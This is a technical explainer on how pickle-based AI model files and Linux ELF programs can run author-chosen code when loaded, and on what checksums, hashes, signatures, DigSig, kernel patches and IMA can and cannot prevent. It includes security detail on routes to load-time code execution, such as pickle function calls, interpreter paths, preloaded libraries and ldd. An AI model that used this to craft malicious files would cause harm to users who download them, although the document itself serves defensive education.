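# Code that runs when a file is loaded: ELF executables, pickle model files, and what integrity checks and signatures can stop

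## Files, loaders and integrity checks

A computer file is a sequence of bytes in storage. Even a file that contains a virus does nothing until a program reads it. A loader is software that reads a file and turns it into something usable in memory, such as a running program or an AI model. Some loaders only copy numbers or text, but others let the file's creator choose code that will run on the user's machine.

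Two common formats, ELF and pickle, have loaders that let a file's author run code when the file is loaded. ELF, the Executable and Linkable Format, holds programs and shared libraries on Linux, so people expect it to carry code. They are less likely to expect code in pickle, the Python language's own format for storing objects, because many AI models are shared as pickle files and people tend to think of a model as data. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories (project folders) created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and found pickle-based model files in 929 of them. Neither format contains a check that must succeed before the author's code can start.

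### What a loader does with the bytes

The simplest loaders only copy data into memory. When a program loads a table of temperatures this way, a hostile author can put wrong numbers in the table but cannot normally do much else. JSON, a text format for names, values and lists, works this way. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, reading untrusted JSON "does not in itself create an arbitrary code execution vulnerability". There may still be a vulnerability if the program uses the values unsafely or the loader has a bug.

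Some loaders, including pickle's, also follow instructions that they find in the file. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pickle file as a sequence of small instructions for a simple machine inside Python. Some instructions create a number or a piece of text. Others import a Python function by name and call it, and whoever writes the file chooses the name. The file doesn't need to contain the function's code because, according to Python's pickle documentation, pickle stores only the function's name and the loader imports the code from the reader's machine. The documentation opens with a warning that malicious pickle data can execute arbitrary code during loading.

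When the file is a program, the loader also hands control to machine code from the file. The ELF specification, Xinuos' *Program Loading and Dynamic Linking*, states that executable files "statically represent programs". The operating system uses the file to build a process image, which is the program in memory with its instructions, data and working space. The processor then carries out the program author's instructions directly.

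*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) divides the use of an AI model into loading, when the file is read from storage and rebuilt as an object in memory; inference, when the model makes predictions; and training, when its numbers change. The paper says that model files "are not passive inputs". This is compatible with the point about inert files, because a model file becomes active through the framework, the library that runs the model, processing it. The paper also warns that a file can load without incident and still cause harm when somebody asks the model for a prediction.

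### What a model file holds

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, which training has adjusted until the model does its job. The file stores them in arrays, each with a name that identifies where it belongs in the model. Many of these files come from the PyTorch framework, whose *Serialization semantics* (2017) gives a small example. Before any training, a layer with three inputs has an array `weight` containing 1, 1, 1 and an array `bias` containing 0, 0, 0, along with two arrays of running statistics and a counter. A large language model's file holds the same kind of data, but with billions of numbers instead of about a dozen.

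Such a file needs instructions partly because objects in memory have relations to one another that a plain list of numbers loses. In another example from the same PyTorch page, one array holds the numbers 1 to 9, and a second is a view of the even ones, which means it points into the first array and has no numbers of its own. The file has to describe how to rebuild this link, so PyTorch writes the nine numbers once and separately records how each array relates to them. If a user doubles the second array after loading, the first changes as well, to 1, 4, 3, 8, 5, 12, 7, 16, 9.

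A few fixed fields could hold that description, but PyTorch by default uses pickle, a more powerful format that can describe almost any Python object. Since version 1.6.0, PyTorch's save function has produced a ZIP archive by default. In the archive, a file named `data.pkl` holds the pickle instructions, and a folder named `data` normally holds the blocks of raw numbers. Qin and colleagues describe three stages in loading such a file: the framework finds the pickle instructions in the archive, the pickle machine carries them out, and the resulting objects make up the model. The loader therefore copies nearly all of the file's bytes as data and executes the small remainder as instructions.

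Other formats divide the work differently. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) classifies formats in two ways. The first is by what they store: a code-based format such as pickle contains code objects or instructions, while a data-based format only describes the model. The second is by how much of the model they include. A self-contained file has everything that one loading call needs to restore the model, while a weights-only file has just the numbers and requires a program that already defines the model's structure. These two distinctions are easy to confuse. A weights-only file can still leave a risk, because the user has to get the defining program from someone.

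### Why people load files from strangers

Kellas and colleagues explain that engineers and companies reuse models trained by others because training one from scratch takes a lot of computing. The maker runs a short program that trains the model and saves it to a file with some library, and the user writes another that loads the file with the same library. The file passes between them through a model hub, a site where people publish and download models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosts over 3 million models, according to its *Hub documentation*.

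Many of the publishers are not well-known laboratories. Hugging Face (2026) reported that independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of downloads from its site in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Much of their work is adapting models that larger organisations released, for instance by storing a model's numbers with less precision so that it fits on a smaller computer. Someone who wants a version of a famous model small enough for a laptop may therefore download it from a developer with no connection to the laboratory that released the original.

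The user also cannot count on other users to have found any problem first. The 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of the models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads each.

### Well-formed, intact, harmless

When people say that a file has been "checked" or "verified", they can mean any of three things: that it follows the rules of its format (well-formedness), that its bytes are the expected ones (integrity), or that what it does is harmless (safety). Passing a test for one of these gives very little information about the others.

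A pickle file that calls a destructive function can be well-formed, because the format allows function calls, and a loader that accepts the file is working correctly. The file can also pass an integrity check if its hostile author published it, or if someone with the authority to approve files approved it by accident or was deceived into approving it. A harmless file can fail the check. If a user opens a model and saves it again with a newer library, the copy may contain the same numbers in a different arrangement of bytes, so it no longer matches the original. A broken file can pass if the publisher's disk filled up during saving and the publisher computed the fingerprint from the incomplete file.

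Loaders check to some extent whether a file is well formed, because they cannot load a file they cannot parse, but they may check only what they need. By default, PyTorch writes a checksum, a short value for detecting damage, for each item in its ZIP archive. If a user turns this off, ordinary unzipping software may warn or fail, according to PyTorch's documentation, but PyTorch's own loader still opens the file.

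Safety is the hardest of the three to test because it depends on what the user wanted. Users expect a clean-up tool to delete files, but they don't expect a language model to. Safety is also the property people most readily assume from a reassuring label. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that security-oriented names and claims in documentation strongly influenced how safe they felt. They also found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in model-sharing mechanisms that advertised security, each of which let an attacker run arbitrary code. They concluded that the choice of file format cannot guarantee secure loading.

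### Checksum, hash and signature: a five-byte example

Suppose a file contains only the word `hello`. A computer stores the letters as the numbers 104, 101, 108, 108 and 111. The publisher adds these up and writes the sum, 532, at the end of the file as a checksum. If a faulty disk later changes the `h` to `H`, which is stored as 72, the letters add up to 500. This doesn't match the stored 532, so anyone who checks the sum can tell that something has gone wrong.

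Now suppose someone changes the letters on purpose. They add up the new letters and replace 532 with 500, so the file passes the check. Computing the checksum requires no secret, so anyone who can edit the letters can also edit the sum. Real formats use better arithmetic than addition (PyTorch uses CRC-32), but an attacker can run that too.

Another weakness of the sum is that different files can share it. For example, the letters of `ehllo` also add up to 532. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a standard reference for security terms, addresses both weaknesses by stating that, to protect against a deliberate attacker, the checksum function needs to be well chosen and its result needs to be cryptographically protected.

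An integrity check can use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value, the hash. Nobody knows a practical method for finding a second file with the same hash. According to the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different result. For example, `hello` and `Hello` differ in one bit, but under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, their hashes begin `2cf24dba` and `185f8db3` respectively.

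A hash still needs protection. If the publisher puts it inside the file, or beside the file on the same server, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too, just as with a checksum. Comparing hashes reliably detects the replacement only if the reader got the original hash by a route the intruder doesn't control, such as a printed page, a colleague, or a download from before the break-in. A hash obtained this way is called a "trusted hash".

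A digital signature removes the need for a separate trusted hash for every file. The publisher creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one secret and makes the other public. The publisher then uses the private key and the hash of `hello` to compute a signature, which anyone can check against the file and the public key. If an intruder changes the file to `Hello`, the check fails, and the intruder cannot compute a valid new signature without the private key. The signature can therefore safely be stored inside the file or next to it. NIST's glossary entry for *digital signature* lists origin authentication and data integrity among the things a signature provides. The signature ties the bytes to the private key, and so to whoever holds that key.

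Checking a signature still requires trust, now in the public key. An intruder can make a new pair of keys, sign `Hello` with the new private key and offer the new public key along with the file, and the signature will verify. The reader therefore has to know beforehand which key belongs to the publisher. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) describes the usual arrangement, in which a certification authority confirms the signer's identity and the checking machine keeps a store of authorities that it accepts. The paper also lists what can go wrong, including theft of the private key, misplaced trust in a key, and the signing of malicious code. Malicious code that has been signed still passes the check, because the signature shows who approved those exact bytes, not whether they should have been approved.

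A keyed hash takes less computation than a digital signature and relies on one secret shared by the maker and the checker. The Python documentation suggests it for pickle data that somebody might have tampered with. It suits an organisation that reads back its own files, but not a public download, because anyone who could check the value could also forge it.

### The question of order

These checks can prevent malicious code in a file from running only if they finish before the file is loaded. Suppose a user has a model file and a trusted hash for it, but an intruder has added an instruction to the file that calls a function. A program that compares the file's hash with the trusted one before loading will reject the file, so the function is never called. A program that loads the model first will call the function and detect the change only afterwards, provided the intruder's code hasn't already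 altered the program to prevent the comparison.

For any format, we need to know when code chosen by the file's author can first run and which tests the file has passed by then. The loader may have checked only that the opening bytes look right, or it may have read a complete and well-formed description. Something may also have verified a signature before the loader started.

Whether a file's code can run depends on the software that loads it as well as on the file's format. Cooper and colleagues note that the software that verifies a signature may come from the signed program's developer or be part of the operating system, so a program file may be subject to a mandatory check on one machine but not on another. With model files, the version of the loader can change the outcome. PyTorch can restrict its pickle loader to an approved list of functions and classes, and does so by default from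 version 2.6. With default settings, these newer versions reject a file that calls an unlisted function, while older versions call the function. The program that loads the model can turn the restriction off. An environment variable, which is set outside the program, can also turn it off if the program doesn't specify the setting itself.

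## How Linux loads and starts an ELF program

When someone types a program's name into a terminal, the shell runs the file through `execve`, or exec for short, a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The call replaces the program in a process with a new one. The kernel has a handler for each file format it can run, and cpu.land's *how to run a program* explains that the kernel tries each handler in turn until one succeeds. The handler for ELF is one long function in the Linux kernel's *binfmt_elf.c*.

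Suppose the file is a small program named `greet` that passes the word `hello` to a function in a shared library, `libhello.so`. The function prints the word using the C library, the shared library that supplies basic services to most Linux programs. The kernel, the dynamic linker and some start-up code all run before `greet` reaches `main()`, the function that C programmers treat as the start of a program. Code from the makers of `greet` and `libhello.so` may also run before then.

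### The ELF header and the program headers

An ELF file starts with the ELF header, which is 64 bytes long on a 64-bit machine. Xinuos' *ELF Object File Format* (2025) defines its fields. The fields that matter for starting `greet` are below, with invented but realistic values. Numbers that start with 0x are hexadecimal (base 16).

| Field | Value in `greet` | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Magic number (first four bytes of `e_ident`) | 0x7f, then `ELF` | Marks the file as ELF |
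| `e_type` | 2 | An executable file; 3 would mean a shared object |
| `e_machine` | 62 | Code for an x86-64 processor |
| `e_entry` | 0x401040 | Address of the program's own first instruction |
| `e_phoff` | 64 | Where in the file the program headers start |
| `e_phentsize` | 56 | Size of one program header in bytes |
| `e_phnum` | 7 | Number of program headers |

A program header is an entry that tells the loader about one segment, or gives it some other information it needs to start the program. Many ELF files also have section headers, which divide the same bytes more finely for the tools that build programs, but the kernel ignores these when it runs a file. According to Xinuos' *Program Loading*, a program header has the following fields, plus one for a physical address that ordinary programs don't use:

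- `p_type` gives the kind of entry.
- `p_offset` gives the position in the file where the segment's bytes start.
- `p_vaddr` gives the memory address where the segment should start.
- `p_filesz` gives the number of bytes the segment has in the file.
- `p_memsz` gives the number of bytes it has in memory, which may be larger.
- `p_flags` gives the permissions as a sum: 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute.
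- `p_align` gives the alignment, which limits the addresses where the segment can start.

Three of the seven program headers in `greet` have the type `PT_LOAD` and describe segments to place in memory. A `PT_INTERP` entry points to the path of the dynamic linker, which the specification also calls the interpreter. On an x86-64 machine, the path is usually `/lib64/ld-linux-x86-64.so.2`. A `PT_DYNAMIC` entry points to information for the dynamic linker, and a `PT_NOTE` entry points to a label. A `PT_GNU_STACK` entry controls whether the processor may execute instructions on the program's stack, its working area for function calls. The seven headers take up 7 × 56 = 392 bytes, directly after the ELF header.

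The three loadable segments look like this:

| Segment | `p_flags` | `p_offset` | `p_vaddr` | `p_filesz` | `p_memsz` | Pages in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers and constants | 4 (read) | 0x0 | 0x400000 | 0x600 | 0x600 | One: 0x400000 to 0x400fff |
| Code | 5 (read, execute) | 0x1000 | 0x401000 | 0x1a00 | 0x1a00 | Two: 0x401000 to 0x402fff |
| Variables | 6 (read, write) | 0x3000 | 0x403000 | 0x300 | 0x1500 | Two: 0x403000 to 0x404fff |

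A page is the smallest block of memory that can have its own permissions. On x86-64 it is normally 4,096 bytes (0x1000), so the last three hexadecimal digits of an address give the position within a page. All three segments have a `p_align` of 0x1000. The specification requires a segment's file offset and its address to leave the same remainder when divided by the page size, because the kernel maps whole pages of the file to whole pages of memory. If the variables started at offset 0x2e00 in the file, their address would also have to end in `e00`.

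### What the kernel tests

The kernel first runs some simple consistency checks on the file. The first four bytes must be the ELF magic number, and the file type must be executable or shared object. Many programs have the shared-object type because it lets the kernel choose where in memory to put them. The processor number must be one that the kernel supports, and the file must be on a filesystem that lets the kernel map files into memory. If any check fails, the ELF handler rejects the file.

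Next the kernel reads the program headers. In a 64-bit program, each must be exactly 56 bytes, and together they must take up between 1 and 65,536 bytes, so there can be at most 1,170 of them.

The kernel then searches the program headers for a `PT_INTERP` entry, which contains the path to another file. It checks that the path has a plausible length and ends with a zero byte. It then opens the file, checks that it too has the ELF magic number and suits the processor, and reads its program headers. If the program has no `PT_INTERP` entry, the kernel skips these steps.

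A file can pass these tests without following the specification. The specification allows only one `PT_INTERP` entry and requires it to come before all loadable segments, but the kernel's search enforces neither rule. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux-specific ELF idiosyncrasies*, when a file has several entries of one of these types, the kernel uses the first `PT_INTERP` entry and the last `PT_GNU_STACK` entry.

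Up to this point the kernel can still reject the file and return an error to the program that made the exec call. After a final processor-specific check, it discards the old program, which includes killing its other threads, releasing its memory and resetting its signal handlers (Drysdale, 2015, *How programs get run*). While placing the new program's segments, the kernel then checks that none has a file size larger than its memory size and that none extends past the memory available to programs. If one of these checks fails, the process terminates, because the old program is no longer there to receive an error.

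### Mapping the segments

The kernel now maps each `PT_LOAD` segment, which means it records which bytes of the file correspond to a range of addresses in the process, and what permissions that range has. It usually doesn't read the bytes from storage until the process first uses the page they are on. The mapping is private, so when `greet` changes one of its variables, the file on disk stays the same.

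For the code segment of `greet`, the kernel maps two pages of the file, starting at offset 0x1000, to addresses 0x401000 through 0x402fff. The code ends at 0x4029ff. The rest of the second page contains whatever comes next in the file, in this case padding.

The variables need more work, because the segment has 0x300 bytes (768) in the file but 0x1500 bytes (5,376) in memory. The specification defines the extra 4,608 bytes as zeros. They are for variables that have no starting value, and storing thousands of zeros in the file would waste space. The kernel provides them in two steps:

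1. It maps the file page that contains the 768 stored bytes to 0x403000, then overwrites the rest of that page, from 0x403300 to 0x403fff, with zeros. This supplies 3,328 of the extra bytes. Without this step, the variables would start out containing whatever came next in the file.
2. It adds a fresh page of zeros at 0x404000. The segment needs only the first 1,280 bytes of it, but the kernel can't add part of a page.

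A segment's permissions come from the `p_flags` field in its header. The specification lets a system grant more access than these flags specify, except for write access, which must be set explicitly.

The addresses in `greet` are fixed. A position-independent program, in contrast, can run at any address. Its segments typically start from address 0, and the kernel adds a partly random shift to all their addresses. With a shift of 0x555555554000, for example, an entry point of 0x1040 becomes 0x555555555040. The shift makes it hard for an attacker who finds a bug in the program to predict where its code is. It doesn't stop hostile code that the program's author put in the file, because the kernel shifts the entry point by the same amount and execution still starts where the author intended.

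### Which instruction runs first

Mapping a segment doesn't run any of the code in it, so up to this point only the kernel's own code has been running. Execute permission on the code pages of `greet` lets the processor run instructions from them, but something still has to direct the processor there.

If the program has a `PT_INTERP` entry, the kernel maps the dynamic linker's segments into the process in the same way. It then puts the program's arguments and environment variables on the new stack, along with a list of facts the dynamic linker will need. In Drysdale's example of this list, the nine program headers start at 0x400040, the dynamic linker is at 0x7ff6c1122000, and the program's entry point is at 0x4010c0.

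The kernel's last step is to set the address where the process will continue when the exec call ends. For `greet`, this is the entry point in the dynamic linker's ELF header, adjusted for where the dynamic linker is in memory. The process therefore runs the dynamic linker's code first. On most Linux distributions, the dynamic linker is part of the GNU C Library (glibc), which the user already has and trusts.

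A statically linked program contains all the library code it needs and normally has no `PT_INTERP` entry. Without one, the kernel starts execution at the program's own `e_entry`, so the first instruction to run comes from the file itself.

Even for a dynamically linked program, the file's author can influence which code runs first, because the path in `PT_INTERP` is part of the file. That path normally points to the system's dynamic linker, but the kernel has no list of approved linkers. It accepts any suitable ELF file on the machine that the user is allowed to execute.

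### The dynamic linker's work

The dynamic linker can itself be loaded at different addresses in different processes, so it starts by correcting its own addresses, as Texas Instruments (2011) describes. It then uses `greet`'s `PT_DYNAMIC` entry to find a table of tagged values, whose tag names all start with `DT_`. Each `DT_NEEDED` tag names a library. `greet` has two, for `libhello.so` and the C library, `libc.so.6`. `libhello.so`'s own table also lists the C library. The dynamic linker follows these lists until it has found all the libraries, and loads each one only once.

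Xinuos' *Dynamic Linking* describes how the dynamic linker finds a library. If the library's name contains a slash, the linker treats it as a path. Otherwise it searches the directories in the `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` environment variable, then those in the file's `DT_RUNPATH` tag, and finally the system's default directories. It ignores `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` for programs that run with the privileges of the file's owner or group instead of the user's, because otherwise a user could make a privileged program load any library. If it finds an ELF file with the right name but for the wrong kind of machine, it skips the file and keeps searching.

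Users can also add libraries that aren't in the program's list. According to *The Linux loading process*, which follows glibc's dynamic linker step by step, any libraries named in the environment variable `LD_PRELOAD` or the file `/etc/ld.so.preload` load before the ones in that list. Two people can therefore run identical copies of `greet` and execute different code. Checking the hash of `greet` doesn't show which `libhello.so` the dynamic linker will find.

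Once a library is in memory, the dynamic linker has to correct the addresses stored in it, a step called relocation. Suppose `libhello.so` has a variable at position 0x4010 that should hold the address of some text at position 0x2000. The load address wasn't known when the library was built, so the file contains a relocation entry, which is an instruction to write the load address plus 0x2000 at position 0x4010. If a process has the library loaded at 0x7f0000000000, the dynamic linker writes 0x7f0000002000 into the eight bytes at 0x7f0000004010.

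Other relocation entries refer to a function or variable by name. `greet` calls a function named `print_greeting` and has a slot for that function's address among its variables, at 0x403018. The dynamic linker looks for the name first in `greet` itself, then in the libraries that `greet` lists, in order, and then in the libraries that those list. It finds `print_greeting` at position 0x1130 in `libhello.so`, so it writes 0x7f0000001130 into the slot. It may postpone finding and writing a function's address until the program first calls that function, unless the environment variable `LD_BIND_NOW` is set to any non-empty value, including `off`.

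Relocation mostly means adding numbers and storing the results, although a long enough series of relocation entries can carry out a computation. One type of relocation also calls code from the file. A library may contain several versions of a function, each for a different generation of processor, along with a small function called a resolver that picks one of them. The dynamic linker has to run the resolver to find out which address to write. A statically linked program has no dynamic linker, so its start-up code runs the resolvers, as the GNU C Library's *libc-start.c* shows.

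### Initialization functions

Many libraries have to set up something, such as a table or a lock, before they can be used. An ELF file can therefore list initialization functions, which run without the program calling them. The `DT_INIT` tag gives the address of one function. `DT_INIT_ARRAY` gives the address of a list of them, and `DT_INIT_ARRAYSZ` gives the size of the list in bytes. On a 64-bit machine each address takes 8 bytes, so a size of 16 means two functions.

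A library's initialization functions must run after those of the libraries it depends on. The GNU C Library (glibc) developers don't seem to have welcomed this rule. In a comment in *dl-init.c*, they wrote that "Stupid users forced the ELF specification to be changed" and argued that users should get the order right themselves instead of leaving the dynamic linker to work it out when the program starts.

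With glibc, the order for `greet` is normally as follows:

1. The dynamic linker runs any pre-initialization functions in `greet` itself. Only the main program can have these, and few programs do.
2. It runs the C library's initialization functions.
3. It runs those of `libhello.so`, which depends on the C library.
4. It jumps to the entry point of `greet`, 0x401040, where a short piece of start-up code calls a function in the C library.
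5. That function runs the initialization functions of `greet`, first the one in `DT_INIT` and then those in `DT_INIT_ARRAY`.
6. It calls `main()`.

The C library, not the dynamic linker, runs the main program's own initialization functions in step 5. The specification allows this because it leaves the choice of caller to the rules for each type of processor.

Code in `libhello.so` can therefore run at step 3, before any instruction at the entry point of `greet`, even if `greet` never calls `print_greeting`. Code in `greet` itself can run at step 1, or earlier through a resolver. If a user starts an unfamiliar program in a debugger and tells it to stop at `main()`, all of this code has already run by the time the debugger stops.

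The same applies to libraries that a program loads later. A running program can load another library by calling `dlopen`, which many applications use for plug-ins. The dynamic linker maps the library, relocates it and runs its initialization functions before `dlopen` returns.

### A tool that only seems to read the file

`ldd` is a standard Linux command that lists the shared libraries a program needs. Its manual page, *ldd(1)*, warns that "you should never employ ldd on an untrusted executable", even though the command looks like a harmless way to examine an unfamiliar file. A programmer came across this warning while working on a CentOS 7 machine and wrote about it in jmmv.dev's *ldd untrusted binaries* (2023). The reaction on social media suggested that many others hadn't known about it either, although somebody had reported the behaviour as a vulnerability years earlier (CVE-2009-5064).

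Some versions of `ldd` can run unexpected code when inspecting a file, because the file specifies which dynamic linker to use. `ldd` normally starts the standard dynamic linker with an environment variable that makes it list the libraries and stop. In some circumstances, however, these versions execute the program directly and rely on its dynamic linker to respond to the variable. If the file names a different linker, that linker may ignore the variable and do something else, and the program itself may run too. According to the manual, the original glibc version of `ldd` could do this until version 2.27, although most distributions shipped a modified version that didn't.

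The `ldd` manual recommends `objdump -p` as a safer alternative for untrusted files. This command prints the program headers and the dynamic table without starting the program or its dynamic linker. It shows only the libraries that the file itself lists, not the libraries that those need in turn. To get the full list, a tool has to find each library and read its dynamic table too. `ldd` uses the dynamic linker for this because the linker already has the code to do so.

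### No place for a required signature

The kernel checks only that the parts of the file it uses are well formed. The ELF handler doesn't compute a hash of the file or look for a signature. Suppose somebody uses a hex editor to change the `h` of `hello` in `greet` to an `H`. The magic number, file type, processor number and program headers stay the same, so the kernel accepts the file and the program prints `Hello`. The kernel would also accept the file if an instruction in the code segment had been changed.

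The handler could not perform such a check using the ELF header alone, because the header has no field for the expected value. Besides the fields in the first table, it contains a version number, processor flags, its own size, and the position, size and number of the section headers. Some of its first 16 bytes indicate the word size, byte order and operating system conventions. The last seven of those 16 are spare, and under the specification they are set to zero and programs should ignore them. Program headers have no field for a hash or signature either.

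The ELF format's use of the word "hash" can mislead people. A library normally has a `DT_HASH` tag, or a substitute for it, which points to a table that helps the dynamic linker find names quickly. The specification includes the function that computes the values in this table. For a two-letter name, it multiplies the first letter's code by 16 and adds the second letter's code, so `ab` (97 × 16 + 98) and `bR` (98 × 16 + 82) both give 1,650. Such clashes don't matter in a lookup table, because the dynamic linker also compares the full names, but the function would be useless for detecting tampering. The values also cover only the names, not the code.

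ELF is extensible, so a publisher can add a signature to a file in a dedicated section. A loader that doesn't check for the signature ignores it, and a file without one is still a valid ELF file. Linux also has separate integrity systems that can block a file before it runs.

The build ID is the value most easily mistaken for an integrity check. Build tools usually put this identifier into a program, and the `PT_NOTE` entry in `greet` points to one. It is often 20 bytes long and looks like a cryptographic hash. In many cases it started out as one, because the GNU linker, which assembles the finished file, can compute it as a SHA-1 hash of the file's contents. But the linker can also use a random number or a value that the developer supplies.

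The build ID identifies files that belong together. Developers often remove the debugging information from a program before they publish it and keep it in a separate file. When the program crashes, a debugger uses the build ID to find the matching debugging file. For this to work, the build ID must stay the same when the developer removes the information, even though the program's bytes change. A legitimate copy of a program may therefore have a build ID that no longer matches a hash of its contents.

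The kernel's ELF handler doesn't use the build ID, which is stored in a note. Xinuos makes notes optional and leaves the meaning of their contents to whoever defines them. The edited copy of `greet` that prints `Hello` still has the original's build ID, but someone could change the build ID as easily as they changed the `h`.

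## Checking an ELF file before it runs

The kernel's ELF handler accepts any file with well-formed headers, so anyone who wants Linux to run only approved programs has to add a check. They have to choose where to store the signature, which bytes it covers, when the kernel verifies it, and what happens to unsigned files.

### DigSig: signatures inside the file

*DigSig* (Apvrille, Gordon and colleagues, 2004) describes a kernel module, developed by engineers from Ericsson, IBM and Trusted Logic, that blocks unsigned ELF files. An administrator first signs every trusted program and library with a tool named BSign, which hashes the file's code and data segments and stores an RSA signature of that hash in a new part of the file. The administrator then removes the private key from the machine and gives the public key to the kernel module.

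DigSig checks a file when a process asks to map it into executable memory, which happens both when a program starts and when a shared library is loaded. If `greet` has a valid signature but `libhello.so` doesn't, the kernel refuses to map the library, and `greet` fails before any of the library's initialization functions run.

This takes time, because the kernel has to read and hash whole segments that it would otherwise read only as needed. The developers ran the command `ls -Al`, which lists files, 100 times on a 2.2 GHz Pentium 4. It took 4 milliseconds on average without DigSig and 41 with it. DigSig therefore keeps a cache of files that have passed, up to 512 by default, and removes a file from it when somebody opens that file for writing. With this cache, the average fell to 4 milliseconds.

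Compiling a Linux kernel, which starts many short-lived programs, took about 19 minutes with or without DigSig. The runs with DigSig finished a second or two sooner, presumably by chance, since they spent about half a second longer in kernel code. The tests used 1,024-bit keys and the SHA-1 hash function, both now considered too weak for signatures by cryptographers.

A signature stays valid after somebody discovers a security hole in the signed program. DigSig can read a list of revoked signatures at startup, which saves the administrator from making new keys and signing the whole system again (this takes an hour for Fedora Core 1). DigSig stops accepting additions to the list once it receives the public key and begins enforcing, because an intruder could otherwise disable the machine by revoking the signatures of essential programs.

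DigSig can't protect against an attacker with administrator (root) privileges, who can unload the module. It checks ELF files but not scripts. It never became part of the standard kernel.

### A 2013 proposal for the kernel's ELF handler

Secure Boot is a firmware feature that lets a computer start only signed operating systems. Linux's kexec function starts a second kernel from the first without going through the firmware, so an intruder could use it to get around Secure Boot. One developer proposed disabling kexec on machines that use Secure Boot, but administrators need it to save the contents of memory after a crash. Goyal (2013), in *[PATCH 0/3] ELF executable signing and verification*, suggested signing the program that calls kexec and giving the necessary privilege only to signed programs.

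Goyal's patches put the check in the ELF handler itself. A signing tool adds a `.signature` section to the program, with a signature that covers only the `PT_LOAD` segments. The first of these segments normally includes the ELF header. Adding a section changes three header fields that describe the section headers, so Goyal left those fields out of the hash to keep the signature valid. This does little harm because the kernel ignores section headers when it runs the program.

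When someone starts a signed program, the kernel maps its segments, locks their pages in memory and verifies the signature. By then the kernel has discarded the old program, so a failed check kills the process. In a demonstration from Goyal's instructions, a small test program signed with the kernel's own key runs normally, but the same program signed with an unknown key produces only the word `Killed`.

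Unsigned programs could still run. Someone who altered a signed program could therefore remove its signature, and the kernel would run the altered program without the extra privilege. That was enough to protect kexec, but it wouldn't have stopped hostile programs from running.

The patches also block signed programs that need a dynamic linker. The signature covers only one file, and a dynamic linker would load unchecked code from other files into the same process. The patches don't prevent a statically linked program from loading a library with `dlopen`, so Goyal advised people not to sign programs that do this.

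Other kernel developers disagreed with several of these choices. Eric Biederman (2013) wanted the signature in a segment, because "Sections are for the linker not the kernel." He also thought the signature should come after all the other segments and cover every one of them, not only the `PT_LOAD` ones, since the loader presumably has to look at them all.

Mimi Zohar, who maintains the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), questioned the need for another method, since IMA can already check signatures on files. Zohar also wanted signatures appended to the end of programs, as they are for kernel modules, which are also ELF files. Goyal had put the signature in a section so that developers could still strip debugging information from a program after signing it. Zohar doubted that locking pages would remain practical once every program on a machine was signed, because locked pages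 stay in memory even when unused.

In the same exchange, H. Peter Anvin (2013) asked whether signatures would mean banning prelink, a tool that speeds up programs by working out addresses in advance and writing them into the files on disk. Those writes change the signed bytes.

Two months later, Goyal (2013), in *[PATCH 4/4] binfmt_elf*, took up part of this advice. The patch used IMA's functions to find and verify the signature, and gave a new privilege, `CAP_SIGNED`, to programs that passed. A later version, in September, still worked only with statically linked programs. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2013), another senior kernel developer, called this "a really big restriction" that made the feature more or less unusable for distributions.

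Linux never added the check to its ELF handler. Instead, Linux 3.17, released in 2014, added a system call by Goyal, `kexec_file_load`. With this call, the running kernel reads the second kernel's file itself and can require a valid signature on it, so it no longer has to trust the program that makes the request.

### Time of check and time of use

Goyal locked the pages because Linux can reread parts of a program from disk after verifying it. Suppose the kernel hashes all of `greet`, finds that the signature matches and starts the program. If memory later runs short, the kernel can discard a page of `greet`'s code and read it from the file again when needed, but nothing checks this second read. If someone has changed the data on disk in the meantime, or if a hostile disk returns different bytes the second time, `greet` will execute instructions that the kernel never verified.

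Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. It can occur wherever one step verifies data and a later step fetches it again. A locked page stays in memory, so the kernel never has to fetch it a second time. Other processes could also use debugging functions to change a signed program in memory, and Goyal's to-do list included blocking this.

DigSig tries to stop the file from changing. Linux normally blocks writes to a program's file while the program is running, but doesn't do this for shared libraries. DigSig adds a similar lock for libraries, which applies even to root. Both locks work only on one machine, so if `greet` is on a network drive, somebody can change it from another computer while it runs. DigSig checks files on network (NFS) drives every time they load instead of relying on its cache, but can't protect them after that.

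### IMA appraisal

The systems below keep the expected hash or signature outside the ELF file, so they can also check files in other formats.

| System | What the kernel hashes | When | Where the expected value is | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMA appraisal | The whole file | On first use, and on the next use after a change | An attribute stored with the file | The kernel can block the file |
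| fs-verity | Each block of a file | When reading the block from storage | A hash tree stored with the file, optionally with a signature | The read fails |
| dm-verity | Each block of a storage volume | When reading the block from storage | A hash tree on disk; boot software supplies the top hash and an optional signature | The read fails, or the machine restarts if so configured |
| IPE | Nothing itself; it relies on the two verity systems and the boot process | When a process tries to execute or map code | A signed policy listing the properties or hashes it accepts | The kernel refuses the request |

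IMA originally only recorded hashes. If malware turned up on one machine, an administrator could search the logs of others for the same hash. *Signing programs for Linux* (Edge, 2017) reports a talk by the developer Matthew Garrett about IMA appraisal, a later addition that can also block files. Appraisal compares a file with a hash or signature in `security.ima`, an extended attribute (a labelled value that the filesystem stores alongside the file's contents).

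The administrator writes a policy that specifies which files to check, such as every file that root runs. The policy can also treat a missing signature as a failure, so that deleting a file's signature doesn't bypass the check.

A plain hash in the attribute needs protection from tampering. The kernel prevents unprivileged users from changing the attribute, but it can't stop someone from removing the disk and editing it on another computer. The extended verification module (EVM) addresses this by storing a hash or signature that covers the attributes, the file's owner and other details, including the inode number. The filesystem assigns this number when it creates the file, so a distribution can't know it in advance and can't supply EVM signatures with its packages.

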